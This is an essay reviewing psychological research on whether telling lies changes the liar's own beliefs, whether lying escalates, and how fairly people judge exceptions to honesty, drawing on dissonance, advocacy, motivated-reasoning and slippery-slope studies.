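In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky recalls hearing someone claim that rationalists ought to practise lying so that they could consider a forbidden idea about astronomy without worrying what the Church would think. He calls this "a terrible solution" but accepts that the problem is real, because people who tell fewer routine lies than usual may be more afraid of others finding out what they believe, and that fear can influence what they let themselves believe. He also thinks that asking "Is this literally true?" of every sentence helps people see through their own distortions.

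Both predictions could be partly right. Telling a lie might move the liar's belief slightly towards the lie and still do less damage than having to believe it sincerely. Most experiments have tested only whether belief moves at all.

### A dollar for a lie

The psychologist Leon Festinger thought that people who say the opposite of what they believe feel cognitive dissonance, and may relieve it by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

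The experimenter then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. This participant was really an undergraduate working for the researchers, and she said a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting. A control group told no lie. An interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group.

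Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted that the smaller payment would have the larger effect. They took the amount of dissonance to depend on

*D* / (*D* + *C*),

where *D* stands for the thoughts that conflict with what the person said and *C* for the thoughts that fit with it, including good reasons for saying it. Suppose *D* is 4, and that $1 contributes 1 to *C* while $20 contributes 12. These numbers are invented, but they give 0.8 for the cheap lie and only 0.25 for the expensive one. A student with $20 can tell himself that he lied for the money, so he has less need to decide that he enjoyed the pegs.

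If this is right, people contain a lie better when they have an obvious reason for telling it. But each group had only 20 students, after the researchers left out seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five of the eleven had been suspicious, three had refused the job, two had told the woman the truth, and one had asked for her phone number so that he could explain. The last six may matter, because students who insist on the truth are probably less likely than others to change their minds. Four of them were in the $1 group, so leaving them out may have raised that group's average.

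### Arguing for higher fees

Psychologists call this method induced compliance. In later versions, they usually asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and varied how free the students felt to refuse rather than how much they were paid. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

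*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group did the same after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated their support for the rise from 1 to 9, and most had also done so at least a week earlier.

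| | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

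Whether students were free to refuse made no difference to their opinions (−0.03 standard deviations), although one earlier meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.81 for the method. Writing arguments for higher fees raised support for them by 0.26 standard deviations. Support among the students who wrote these arguments rose by one point, but the arguments explain only about half of that, because support also rose among students who wrote about other policies. On average, the students who argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them.

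Dissonance could explain the effect of writing, since students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted. But Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that this discomfort changed their opinions. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. If so, some of the change may have been reasonable, because a student who had never considered the case for higher fees might have learned that there is one.

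The students in the newer experiment weren't lying, either. They were asked to argue for one side whatever their own opinion, so they didn't have to pretend to be sincere. Festinger and Carlsmith's students told a real lie to someone who seemed to believe it. The newer experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about advocacy than about lying. It also measured opinions only straight after the writing.

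Critics of the replication pointed out that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, which might have hidden the effect of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that people in the low-choice groups of nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet the researchers who ran those studies had still taken the results as support for the theory. They also found that about a hundred earlier essay studies averaged 17 people per group. A study would need about 86 per group to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

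### Suiting the words to the listener

People often shade the truth to suit their listeners without telling an outright lie. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students a description of a man that included some ambiguous behaviour, which could seem, say, confident or conceited. The students then described him to someone who supposedly either liked or disliked him. Their descriptions were kinder when the listener liked the man and harsher when the listener didn't.

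Later, the students' own memories and opinions of the man had moved in the same direction, and the distortion grew over time. This shift didn't happen in students who learned the listener's attitude but wrote no message. Higgins and Rholes called the effect "saying is believing". The students may not have noticed that they were distorting anything, so it would have been hard to correct for it.

Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and their colleagues later found a limit to this effect. In experiments published in 2008, they gave people different reasons to tailor their descriptions of a man to the listener. Some wanted to reach a shared view of him with the listener, while others wanted to earn money, be entertaining, or be polite to someone from another social group. All of them adjusted their messages, and some of those with other motives did so even more than those who wanted a shared view. But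 only those who wanted a shared view came to remember the man in a way that matched what they had said.

This result suggests that the guest, who knows they are praising the dinner out of politeness, is at less risk of coming to believe the praise. A new employee who praises the boss's plan in the hope of becoming part of the team may be at greater risk, because they want to agree with the boss as well as please them. The result also fits Festinger and Carlsmith's finding about money. In both cases, people with an obvious outside reason for what they said changed their minds less.

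### Taking a side

Lawyers argue for clients they may not believe, and they learn in training that they can still judge the case fairly. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, tested this claim in ten experiments with 3,104 people. In the first, participants read about Harrison, a finance director on trial for stealing $1.5 million. The researchers told some that he was innocent and others that he was guilty, then assigned each person to defend or prosecute him in a simple game. The five best players on each side would win $10.

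Participants also read about ten things Harrison had once done, five good and five bad, and said which came from his "true self". A defence attorney might say that his real character led him to return extra change to a cashier, and that something more superficial led him to steal a bike. Participants' role affected their answers about as much when they knew he was innocent as when they knew he was guilty.

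The researchers then tried to remove the bias. In the third experiment they warned participants that their role might affect their judgement, and told them that they could win only by judging Harrison accurately. In the ninth they asked roughly 200 professional lawyers to imagine working either for a man accused of publishing trade secrets or for the company suing him. The table shows the average number of good and bad deeds, out of five each, that participants attributed to the accused man's true self. The last column shows how much the number of good deeds minus bad deeds differed between the two sides.

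| Experiment | Defending him: good, bad | Opposing him: good, bad | Difference between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.7, 1.9 | 2.4, 3.4 | 2.8 |
| With a warning and a reason to be accurate | 3.3, 2.2 | 2.9, 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Professional lawyers | 3.4, 2.4 | 2.5, 3.2 | 1.6 |

The difference was half as large in the experiment with the warning, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The lawyers were biased too, even though they gave their answers without having argued for anyone, so expecting to take a side was enough to bias them.

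In the second experiment, interrogators had to befriend Harrison to make him confess, while his attorneys had to frighten him into keeping quiet. The interrogators still thought worse of him than the attorneys did, which suggests that people's beliefs depend more on which side they want to win than on the words they plan to use.

No evidence could settle what someone's "true self" is like, so these judgements may be unusually easy to sway. Other researchers have asked people to predict court rulings, where their answers can turn out right or wrong. In *Extension* (Spamann, 2020), law students showed a bias towards their side within 40 minutes of being randomly assigned a role, and reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy didn't help. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014), the bias remained after people had stopped acting as prosecutor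 or defence counsel, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy.

Containment failed here because a role meant to govern only what people argued also affected what they expected a judge to do. This could cause harm if, for example, a lawyer overestimates a client's chances and advises the client to turn down a good settlement.

Competitive debaters practise arguing for positions they don't hold, so studying them can test whether such practice keeps people's own beliefs from shifting. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random. The researchers asked them factual questions related to the topic and paid them for accuracy. A debater assigned to argue for a tax on meat might, for example, give a higher estimate of the pollution from cattle.

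The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. This happened before the debate began, and neither an hour of hearing both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that matched their side.

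The debaters were still affected, but less than participants in laboratory experiments. Practice may offer some protection, but debaters might also know more about the topics than laboratory participants do, or be unusual in other ways.

### Believing in order to persuade

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A person who believes their own boast has nothing to hide, so they give fewer signs of lying. If Trivers is right, the people who most want to convince others are under the most pressure to believe what they say.

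Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019, in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants took a difficult reasoning test. The researchers then told half of them they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, everyone privately estimated their own performance and could earn money for being accurate. Those who had been told about the reward for persuading others were more overconfident than the rest.

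The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others who had done equally well. According to the researchers' summary for Imperfect Cognitions (2020), a blog on philosophy and psychology, the extra confidence made people more persuasive, through both what they said and how they behaved.

This partly supports the objection, made by a reader of "A Dissent on Honesty", that good liars have to believe their own lies. Confidence helped people persuade others, but the experiments didn't show that they needed it. A skilled actor might seem just as confident without believing what they say. People can also be unsure how well they did on a test, which leaves room for wishful thinking. The guest knows how the dinner tasted, so would find it harder to become sincerely enthusiastic.

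### What liars remember

A liar who still holds an accurate belief at first may lose it later by forgetting which version was true. Whether this happens seems to depend on how the person lied.

In a 2013 experiment, Kathleen Vieira and Sean Lane showed people pictures of objects, then asked them to tell the truth about some and lie about others. They lied either by describing an object they hadn't seen or by denying one they had. Two days later they remembered their invented descriptions better than their false denials, probably because inventing a description takes more thought than saying no.

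Henry Otgaar and his colleagues have repeatedly found that people who falsely deny that something happened tend to forget later that they discussed it with the interviewer. They usually still remember the event itself. Forgetting the lie could still get them into trouble, because they may contradict it or forget to correct it.

People who make up details also risk later remembering them as real. In a 2001 study by Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues, people watched part of a film and then had to answer questions about things that hadn't happened in it. When they resisted, the interviewer pressed them to guess. A week later, some remembered their inventions as part of the film, more often if the interviewer had told them their answer was correct. If a guest falsely praises the sauce and the host agrees, the guest may likewise become more likely to remember it as excellent.

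Knowingly inventing a story can also make people surer that it is false. Danielle Polage (2004) asked students to make up convincing accounts of childhood events that had never happened to them. On average, they believed in the events less afterward, although a small minority believed in them more. Polage's participants were deliberately writing something untrue, whereas Zaragoza's were guessing about a film they had just seen. The student knows that the sentence about willpower is false, and so is closer to Polage's participants. But the student repeats the sentence all term, and these experiments didn't test that much repetition.

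### What partisans say when money is at stake

Political surveys provide some of the best evidence that people can say false things without believing them. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. John Bullock and his colleagues (2015) offered some people a small payment for each correct answer. In one experiment, this reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

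Researchers use the term *expressive responding* for giving an answer to show support for one's side instead of saying what one believes. In a January 2017 survey, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph with the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. At least some of those Trump voters probably saw which crowd was larger and chose the other photograph to show support for him.

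The effect of payments is harder to interpret. A person who distrusts official statistics may still guess that the researchers will use them to mark the answers. If that person thinks unemployment rose but the official figures show that it fell, the payment rewards them for answering "fell". Their answer becomes more accurate without any change in their belief. Payments may also make people think harder about a question they would otherwise have answered carelessly, in which case they didn't know the answer until they thought about it.

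The people who chose "don't know" for money gave up a false answer without giving the true one. Many of them may have had no definite belief to keep separate from what they said.

Other studies have found less expressive responding. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of getting people to answer sincerely about political rumours, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim, and concluded that most people who endorsed the rumours believed them. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that much of the gap between the parties' answers remained when they paid people for correct ones. So some partisans give answers they don't believe, but it would be a mistake to assume that most do.

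These surveys also don't show that skill at lying protects belief, because giving a false answer in a survey takes no skill. Nobody punishes people who answer truthfully, either, whereas the reader who hid their atheism had in mind people who have to profess something or suffer for it. The economist Timur Kuran studied such people in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), including citizens of communist Eastern Europe who praised governments they privately disliked. Many kept their own opinions for years, which supports the idea that a person can profess one thing and believe another. But Kuran also argued that when everyone hides what they think, people stop hearing the arguments against the official view, and younger people may grow up unable to imagine an alternative.

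## Does one lie make the next one easier?

The citizens Kuran describes could praise a government for years without coming to believe in it, but doing so may have made them more willing to lie about other things. Augustine and Mill both warned that lying can become a habit in this way. A guest who praises a dinner she knows was bad may still find it easier to lie again the next week.

### Sixty jars of pennies

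In 2016 Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot published the best-known test of this idea. Participants looked at a photograph of a jar of pennies for three seconds, then advised a partner how much money the jar held. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, supposedly had a worse picture and had to make the final estimate.

In some rounds, both people earned the most when the estimate was accurate, so the advice showed what the participant thought was in each jar. In other rounds, the researchers told the participant that a wrong estimate would pay one or both of them more, and that the partner didn't know this. If someone valued a jar at £20 when accuracy paid more and at £27 when exaggeration did, they had lied by £7.

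| Who gained from the lie | Participants | Did the lies grow over 60 jars? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant gained, partner lost | 55 | Yes |
| Both gained | 55 | Yes |
| Partner gained, participant lost | 55 | No |
| Only the participant gained | 25 | Yes |
| Only the partner gained | 25 | No clear growth |

Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't have learned from experience that bigger lies paid better. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected lies told for the partner too, but lies grew only when the liar had something to gain.

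This is mildly reassuring about prosocial lies, but few of them benefit only the hearer. The guest's compliment also spares the guest an awkward moment and may earn another invitation. Participants exaggerated by an average of £12.84 when both people gained and £7.11 when they gained at the partner's expense, and the lies grew in both cases.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 participants, focusing on a region, mostly the amygdala, that earlier studies had linked to emotion. A lie of a given size produced a weaker signal there late in the session than early on. The researchers then divided the signal for each jar by the size of the lie. For example, if someone exaggerated the value of two jars in a row by £5 each and the signal fell from 10 to 6 (in invented units), the signal per pound fell from 2 to 1.2. The larger this drop was, the more the participant's next lie tended to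 grow.

One interpretation is that lying feels uncomfortable at first and the discomfort fades. In *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary on the experiment, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) wrote that the link with emotion needed better evidence, such as measurements of bodily arousal while people lie. They also described the increase in lying as small.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not assign some participants to tell a first lie and others to tell the truth. The experiment therefore shows that selfish lies grew as the opportunities continued, but not that the earlier lies caused the later ones. Participants may have become bolder as they got used to the game. Daniel Effron and his colleagues found in 2015 that people cheat more when they think their last chance is coming, which might explain a jump near the end, but not a steady rise.

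The lies were also all about pennies, told to the same stranger in one session. The experiment didn't test whether the habit spreads to lies about other subjects and to other people, which would be more worrying. It also can't provide the estimate of harm per lie that the numerical model needs.

### Small steps or a sudden jump

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, tested whether people cheat more when the temptation grows gradually. Participants solved problems over several rounds and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. For some, the pay per problem rose in steps, from 25 cents in the first round to $2.50 in the last. Others could earn nothing by cheating until the last round, when the pay was $2.50 per problem. Both groups faced the same temptation in the last round, but those whose pay had risen in steps cheated more.

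The researchers think people who commit small offences find excuses for them, then use the same excuses for larger ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that in one of their experiments, participants who had just thought about risks and bad outcomes didn't cheat. So even if small offences tend to lead to larger ones, a well-timed reminder of the risks may prevent them.

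Bribery experiments gave the opposite result. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments, the first a five-round auction game. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when it followed minor corruption. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people who face several such decisions in quick succession may dislike acting corruptly repeatedly and prefer to take the whole gain at once.

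These results could both be right. In the problem-solving experiments, people repeated one kind of act, reporting a false score, and only the reward changed. In the bribery experiments, the act itself became more serious, so people may have noticed that they were doing something worse than before. If that is the explanation, the guest's compliments could become more frequent without leading to fraud. But nobody has shown that this is why the results differ, and bribery isn't the same as lying.

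### Studies that can't bear weight

Other people might also fail to notice when someone's dishonesty grows gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in jars that held about $10. They earned more for approving higher estimates but risked a $5 penalty if a random check caught a bad one. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round to the same level. The paper reported that people approved more of the inflated estimates when the change was gradual.

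Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication that did not confirm the result. He also wrote that he had never had the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. Even if the result had held up, the experiment was about tolerating other people's exaggerations, so it would have been weak evidence about whether liars notice their own.

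Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an internal investigation found that her research on why people lie and cheat was based on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure*). The investigation concerned papers other than the one about the jars. Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims.

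In 2012, Gino, Bazerman, Ariely and two colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, all five reported that they could not replicate this, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

A second paper of Ariely's, from 2002, was about deadlines and procrastination. A journal retracted it in September 2026, days after other researchers published evidence of data tampering, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely says his records and memory are not enough to explain the anomalies, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026).

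Neither retraction concerns the experiment with pennies. Garrett collected the data, Garrett and Sharot analysed them, and Ariely helped design the experiment. Welsh and his co-authors had no part in either retracted paper, though their work on caution drew partly on a 2011 paper that Gino co-wrote.

### Making amends, and staying the same

Some people become more generous after lying. Uri Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász reported in 2014 that people who had just made an immoral choice were more likely than others to give to charity. They called this "conscience accounting" and attributed it to guilt that fades with time.

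Donating doesn't make someone honest again, though, and expecting to make amends may do harm. In the same research, people who knew in advance that they could donate behaved less ethically than people who didn't know. The guest who plans to make up for a white lie by bringing good wine next time might therefore tell more white lies.

Diary studies give a better idea of what happens outside the laboratory. Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan (2022) had 632 people record their lies every day for 91 days. About three quarters of the participants consistently told few lies, and nearly 90% of all the lies were small.

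This is hard to square with rapid escalation. Suppose someone starts at one lie a day and becomes just 1% readier to lie with each day that passes. By the end they would be telling

1.01⁹¹ ≈ 2.5

lies a day. If most people's lying grew like that, few of them would have stayed at a low rate for three months.

The diaries could still have missed a slower increase in lying, and keeping a diary of lies may itself restrain people. The participants were also adults who had told white lies for years, so any escalation may have levelled off long before the study. The diaries recorded how many lies people told, but not how serious each one was. Still, they suggest that ordinary people can keep telling occasional small lies without coming to lie constantly.

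### "Just this once"

A permitted exception could weaken a rule even if lying never becomes more comfortable. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains how in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). Ainslie's starting point is that people discount future rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so that a small reward can briefly look better than a larger one when it is close at hand. A simple version of the formula is

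value now = amount ÷ (1 + days of delay).

Suppose a manager asks an employee every Monday whether the weekly report is finished, and it never is. Saying "yes" brings immediate relief worth 6 points, while admitting the truth earns trust worth 11 points a day later. On Monday morning, the one-day delay halves the value of that trust to 5.5 points, so the employee lies.

Ainslie argues that people resist such temptations by adopting personal rules. They treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do on similar occasions, so more is at stake than today's reward. The table shows the total for three Mondays, as seen from the first.

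| Plan | This Monday | Next Monday | The Monday after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie every time | 6.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 7.15 |
| Tell the truth every time | 5.50 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 7.41 |
| Lie today, then tell the truth | 6.00 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 7.91 |

Never lying is better than always lying. But lying this week and then stopping is better than either, and it will look just as good next Monday. Someone who chooses that plan every week will lie every week, even though they sincerely intend to stop each time.

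The points are invented, but experimental evidence supports the idea that grouping choices helps. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for a larger amount of money or pizza when they considered a series of similar choices together.

Ainslie recommends bright lines, boundaries so clear that a person can't easily redraw them while tempted. Some drinkers find "never" easier to keep to than "not too much", because they can always find an argument for one more glass. The employee finds the truth awkward every Monday, so by the same reasoning "I lie when the truth would be awkward" would be a very weak rule for them.

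A rule against lying can still allow exceptions. An exception for lying to save a family from the Gestapo gives the employee almost no guidance about lying at work, because nobody could confuse the two situations. An exception does the most damage when the person can claim it again next week, so it matters more here that exceptions are clear and rare than that there are none.

"Never lie" isn't perfectly clear either. The employee could say "I'm just checking the figures", which might be true and still mislead the manager. Ainslie warns that personal rules can make people reluctant to notice when they have broken them, because admitting a lapse would damage their confidence in the rule. The employee may decide that "nearly finished" was true in order to protect a record of perfect honesty. A strict rule about speech might therefore teach people to look away from doubts, as Strohl's reflex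 argument holds that useful falsehoods do.

### Two emergency days a week

Another weakness of strict rules is that one failure can lead people to give up on them. In a 1975 experiment by Peter Herman and Deborah Mack, dieters who drank a milkshake then ate more ice cream than dieters who didn't, apparently because the milkshake had already spoiled the diet.

Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu (2017) tested a possible remedy. They gave online workers a batch of tedious tasks each day for a week, with a bonus for reaching a target. One group had to work all seven days, and 21% reached the target. Another had to work any five days, and 26% did. A third group had a seven-day target but could excuse themselves twice by using "emergency" days. This group also needed only five days of work, but 53% succeeded.

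Sharif and Shu's explanation is that people don't like using an emergency reserve, so they aim for seven days and save the excuses for when they need them. A missed day also doesn't make them give up. A limited exception can therefore help people keep to a goal better than either a strict rule or a looser one.

There are two reasons to doubt that allowing oneself two emergency lies a week would work as well. The workers' target was to do something, whereas honesty mostly requires people not to do something. A website also recorded whether the workers had done their tasks, but a liar has to count their own lies and may not include "I'm just checking the figures".

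The largest difference is that a missed day of work or exercise mainly affects the person who misses it, while a lie also affects the person who hears it. Being honest on the other six days of the week doesn't undo that effect. Listeners also don't know which statements are the exceptions. Suppose a friend gives you 50 opinions a week and two are lies. That is only 4%, but if five of the opinions are about your work and both lies are among them, 40% of what the friend tells you about your work is false. Kind lies are likely to cluster this way because people tell them where the truth would hurt.

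A fixed weekly number of lies also works badly in emergencies. Someone who had used up two lies praising bad dinners would have none left to protect a person hiding from the Gestapo. The limit could also encourage lying, since someone with a lie left on Sunday evening might look for a chance to use it.

The finding about recovery probably applies better to honesty. A person who has lied once, like a dieter who has drunk a milkshake, may feel that the rule no longer holds. They can prepare for that without permitting any lies in advance, for instance by planning to correct any lapse if they can and return to the rule the same day. If the employee tells the manager on Monday afternoon that the report isn't finished after all, they will have less to explain on Tuesday.

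## Can people judge fairly when a lie is justified?

The employee who told the manager on Monday that the report was finished must recognise the lapse before putting things right that afternoon. The guest who dented a friend's car and kept quiet may never recognise a lapse, having sincerely believed that silence spares the friend's feelings. In the numerical model, making exceptions does worse than the strict rule once a person wrongly approves more than a third of harmful lies, even without other spillovers. Experiments seldom measure that share directly, but many test whether people judge differently when they stand to gain.

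Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a test that David Messick and Keith Sentis ran in 1979. Participants learned that one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work, then said how much someone who had worked ten hours should get. Those who played the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who played the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both principles are defensible, and participants seem to have leaned towards the one that suited them.

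### Building a case for what one wants

Nobody in that experiment could easily have argued that ten hours deserved $500. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that this kind of limit applies generally. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and they accept it only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They are biased in how they search for that justification. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered other things if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

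If Kunda is right, the wording of an exception strongly affects how easily people can justify a lie to themselves. A guest who wants to hide the dent can hardly justify it under the rule "never deceive anyone". But if the rule is "deceive people only to spare their feelings", the guest can justify it by recalling how much the friend loves the car.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) showed that people also examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. They gave students a fake saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. The students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva and watched for a change of colour, which never came. Some students thought a change would mean they had the deficiency, so the unchanged strip was good news. Others thought a change would mean they were healthy. This second group waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again.

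That behaviour might be reasonable. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that people may draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe, rather than because they want them to be true. Suppose 5% of students have a deficiency and a test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the student has it. A bad result is then wrong in 68% of cases, because most of the students tested are healthy, while a good result is wrong in fewer than 1%. So a student has good reason to double-check only a bad result. The guest could make a similar defence, since they may have good evidence that this friend hates hearing about damage.

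### Learning the facts before the role

Researchers can answer this objection by assigning people to sides at random, so that both sides start with the same beliefs on average. If their predictions then differ systematically, at least one side must be biased. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, applied this method to 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. The share among students who played the judges fell in between.

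*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes a 1995 experiment that tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and the other half after making their guesses.

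The researchers expected that people would find it easier to read the evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate they had already made. Consistent with this, about 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

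The effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found that knowing the roles early again made settlement less likely, but the difference was much smaller. The paper counted this as a successful replication, although its own Bayesian analysis favoured no effect.

A finding closer to the guest's situation has weaker support. In 2015 Rafael Di Tella and his colleagues reported that people who could take more money from a partner were more likely to believe that such partners were corrupt, which would give them an excuse for taking it. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar study with a larger sample and did not find this. If anything, beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. So people don't always adopt a convenient belief, and the evidence for bias is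 strongest when they have a side to argue for.

### Does skill protect people?

Clever or well-trained people may not judge their own exceptions to honesty any better than most. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested part of this idea by describing several common biases to people and asking how prone they and others were to each. Most people thought others were more biased, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. The blind spot was, if anything, larger in people who did better on tests of cognitive ability. People with a larger blind spot generally showed no less bias when tested, so the results gave little support to their belief that they were less biased than others.

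Some journalists took this to mean that intelligent people are more biased. But *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that most biases are weaker in more intelligent people, according to the same paper. The bias that matters most here may be an exception. Stanovich and two co-authors (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence and arguments, and found that it had very little relation to intelligence.

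Professional experience doesn't seem to remove bias from conflicts of interest either. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five companies' doubtful accounts. They approved 29% of the accounts when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The gap is modest, but the auditors only imagined these roles, and it may be larger when they could lose a real client.

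Dan Kahan and his colleagues made a stronger claim, that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They showed 1,111 American adults results like these from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants saw only the four counts, without the percentages. Patients did better without the cream, but it is easy to conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were less likely to make this mistake. Other participants saw the same counts in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. People with weak numerical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. For people with strong skills, the difference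 was about 45 points. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. Skilled people seemed to do the harder calculation mainly when the obvious answer went against their politics.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman did not find the pattern in 2017, but Kahan and Ellen Peters reported that year that they had reproduced it with a new sample. In 2021 Emil Persson and his colleagues published a preregistered replication in which bias did not increase with numerical skill. The objection about prior beliefs applies here too, since someone who gets a surprising answer has a good reason to calculate again. The evidence is too weak to conclude that skill makes people worse at judging their own exceptions, but it is safer not to count on skill to protect against bias.

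### What the speaker feels and what the hearer wants

Even a speaker with nothing to gain has to guess what a lie will do for someone else. But speakers, hearers and onlookers largely agree on the principle, and tend to accept lies that prevent unnecessary harm. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Emma Levine in which 67% of participants thought lying was more ethical than telling the truth when the truth would hurt immediately and be of no use to the hearer. When the truth would hurt but be useful, 89% preferred the truth.

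People disagree about particular cases, partly because they notice different things. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018), which Levine co-wrote, reports seven experiments with 3,883 people. Speakers thought more about how deceiving someone would hurt themselves, such as the guilt of breaking a moral rule, while hearers thought more about whether being deceived would help or harm them. Speakers therefore often considered it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while hearers often considered the kind lie more ethical.

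In Hidden Brain's interview *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine recalls a medical scan during which the technician kept silent. Patients in that position may imagine something worse than the truth. Levine suggests the technician could have said that the kidney didn't look as expected, but that a trusted physician would interpret the scan and explain the next steps. That would have been honest and kinder than silence.

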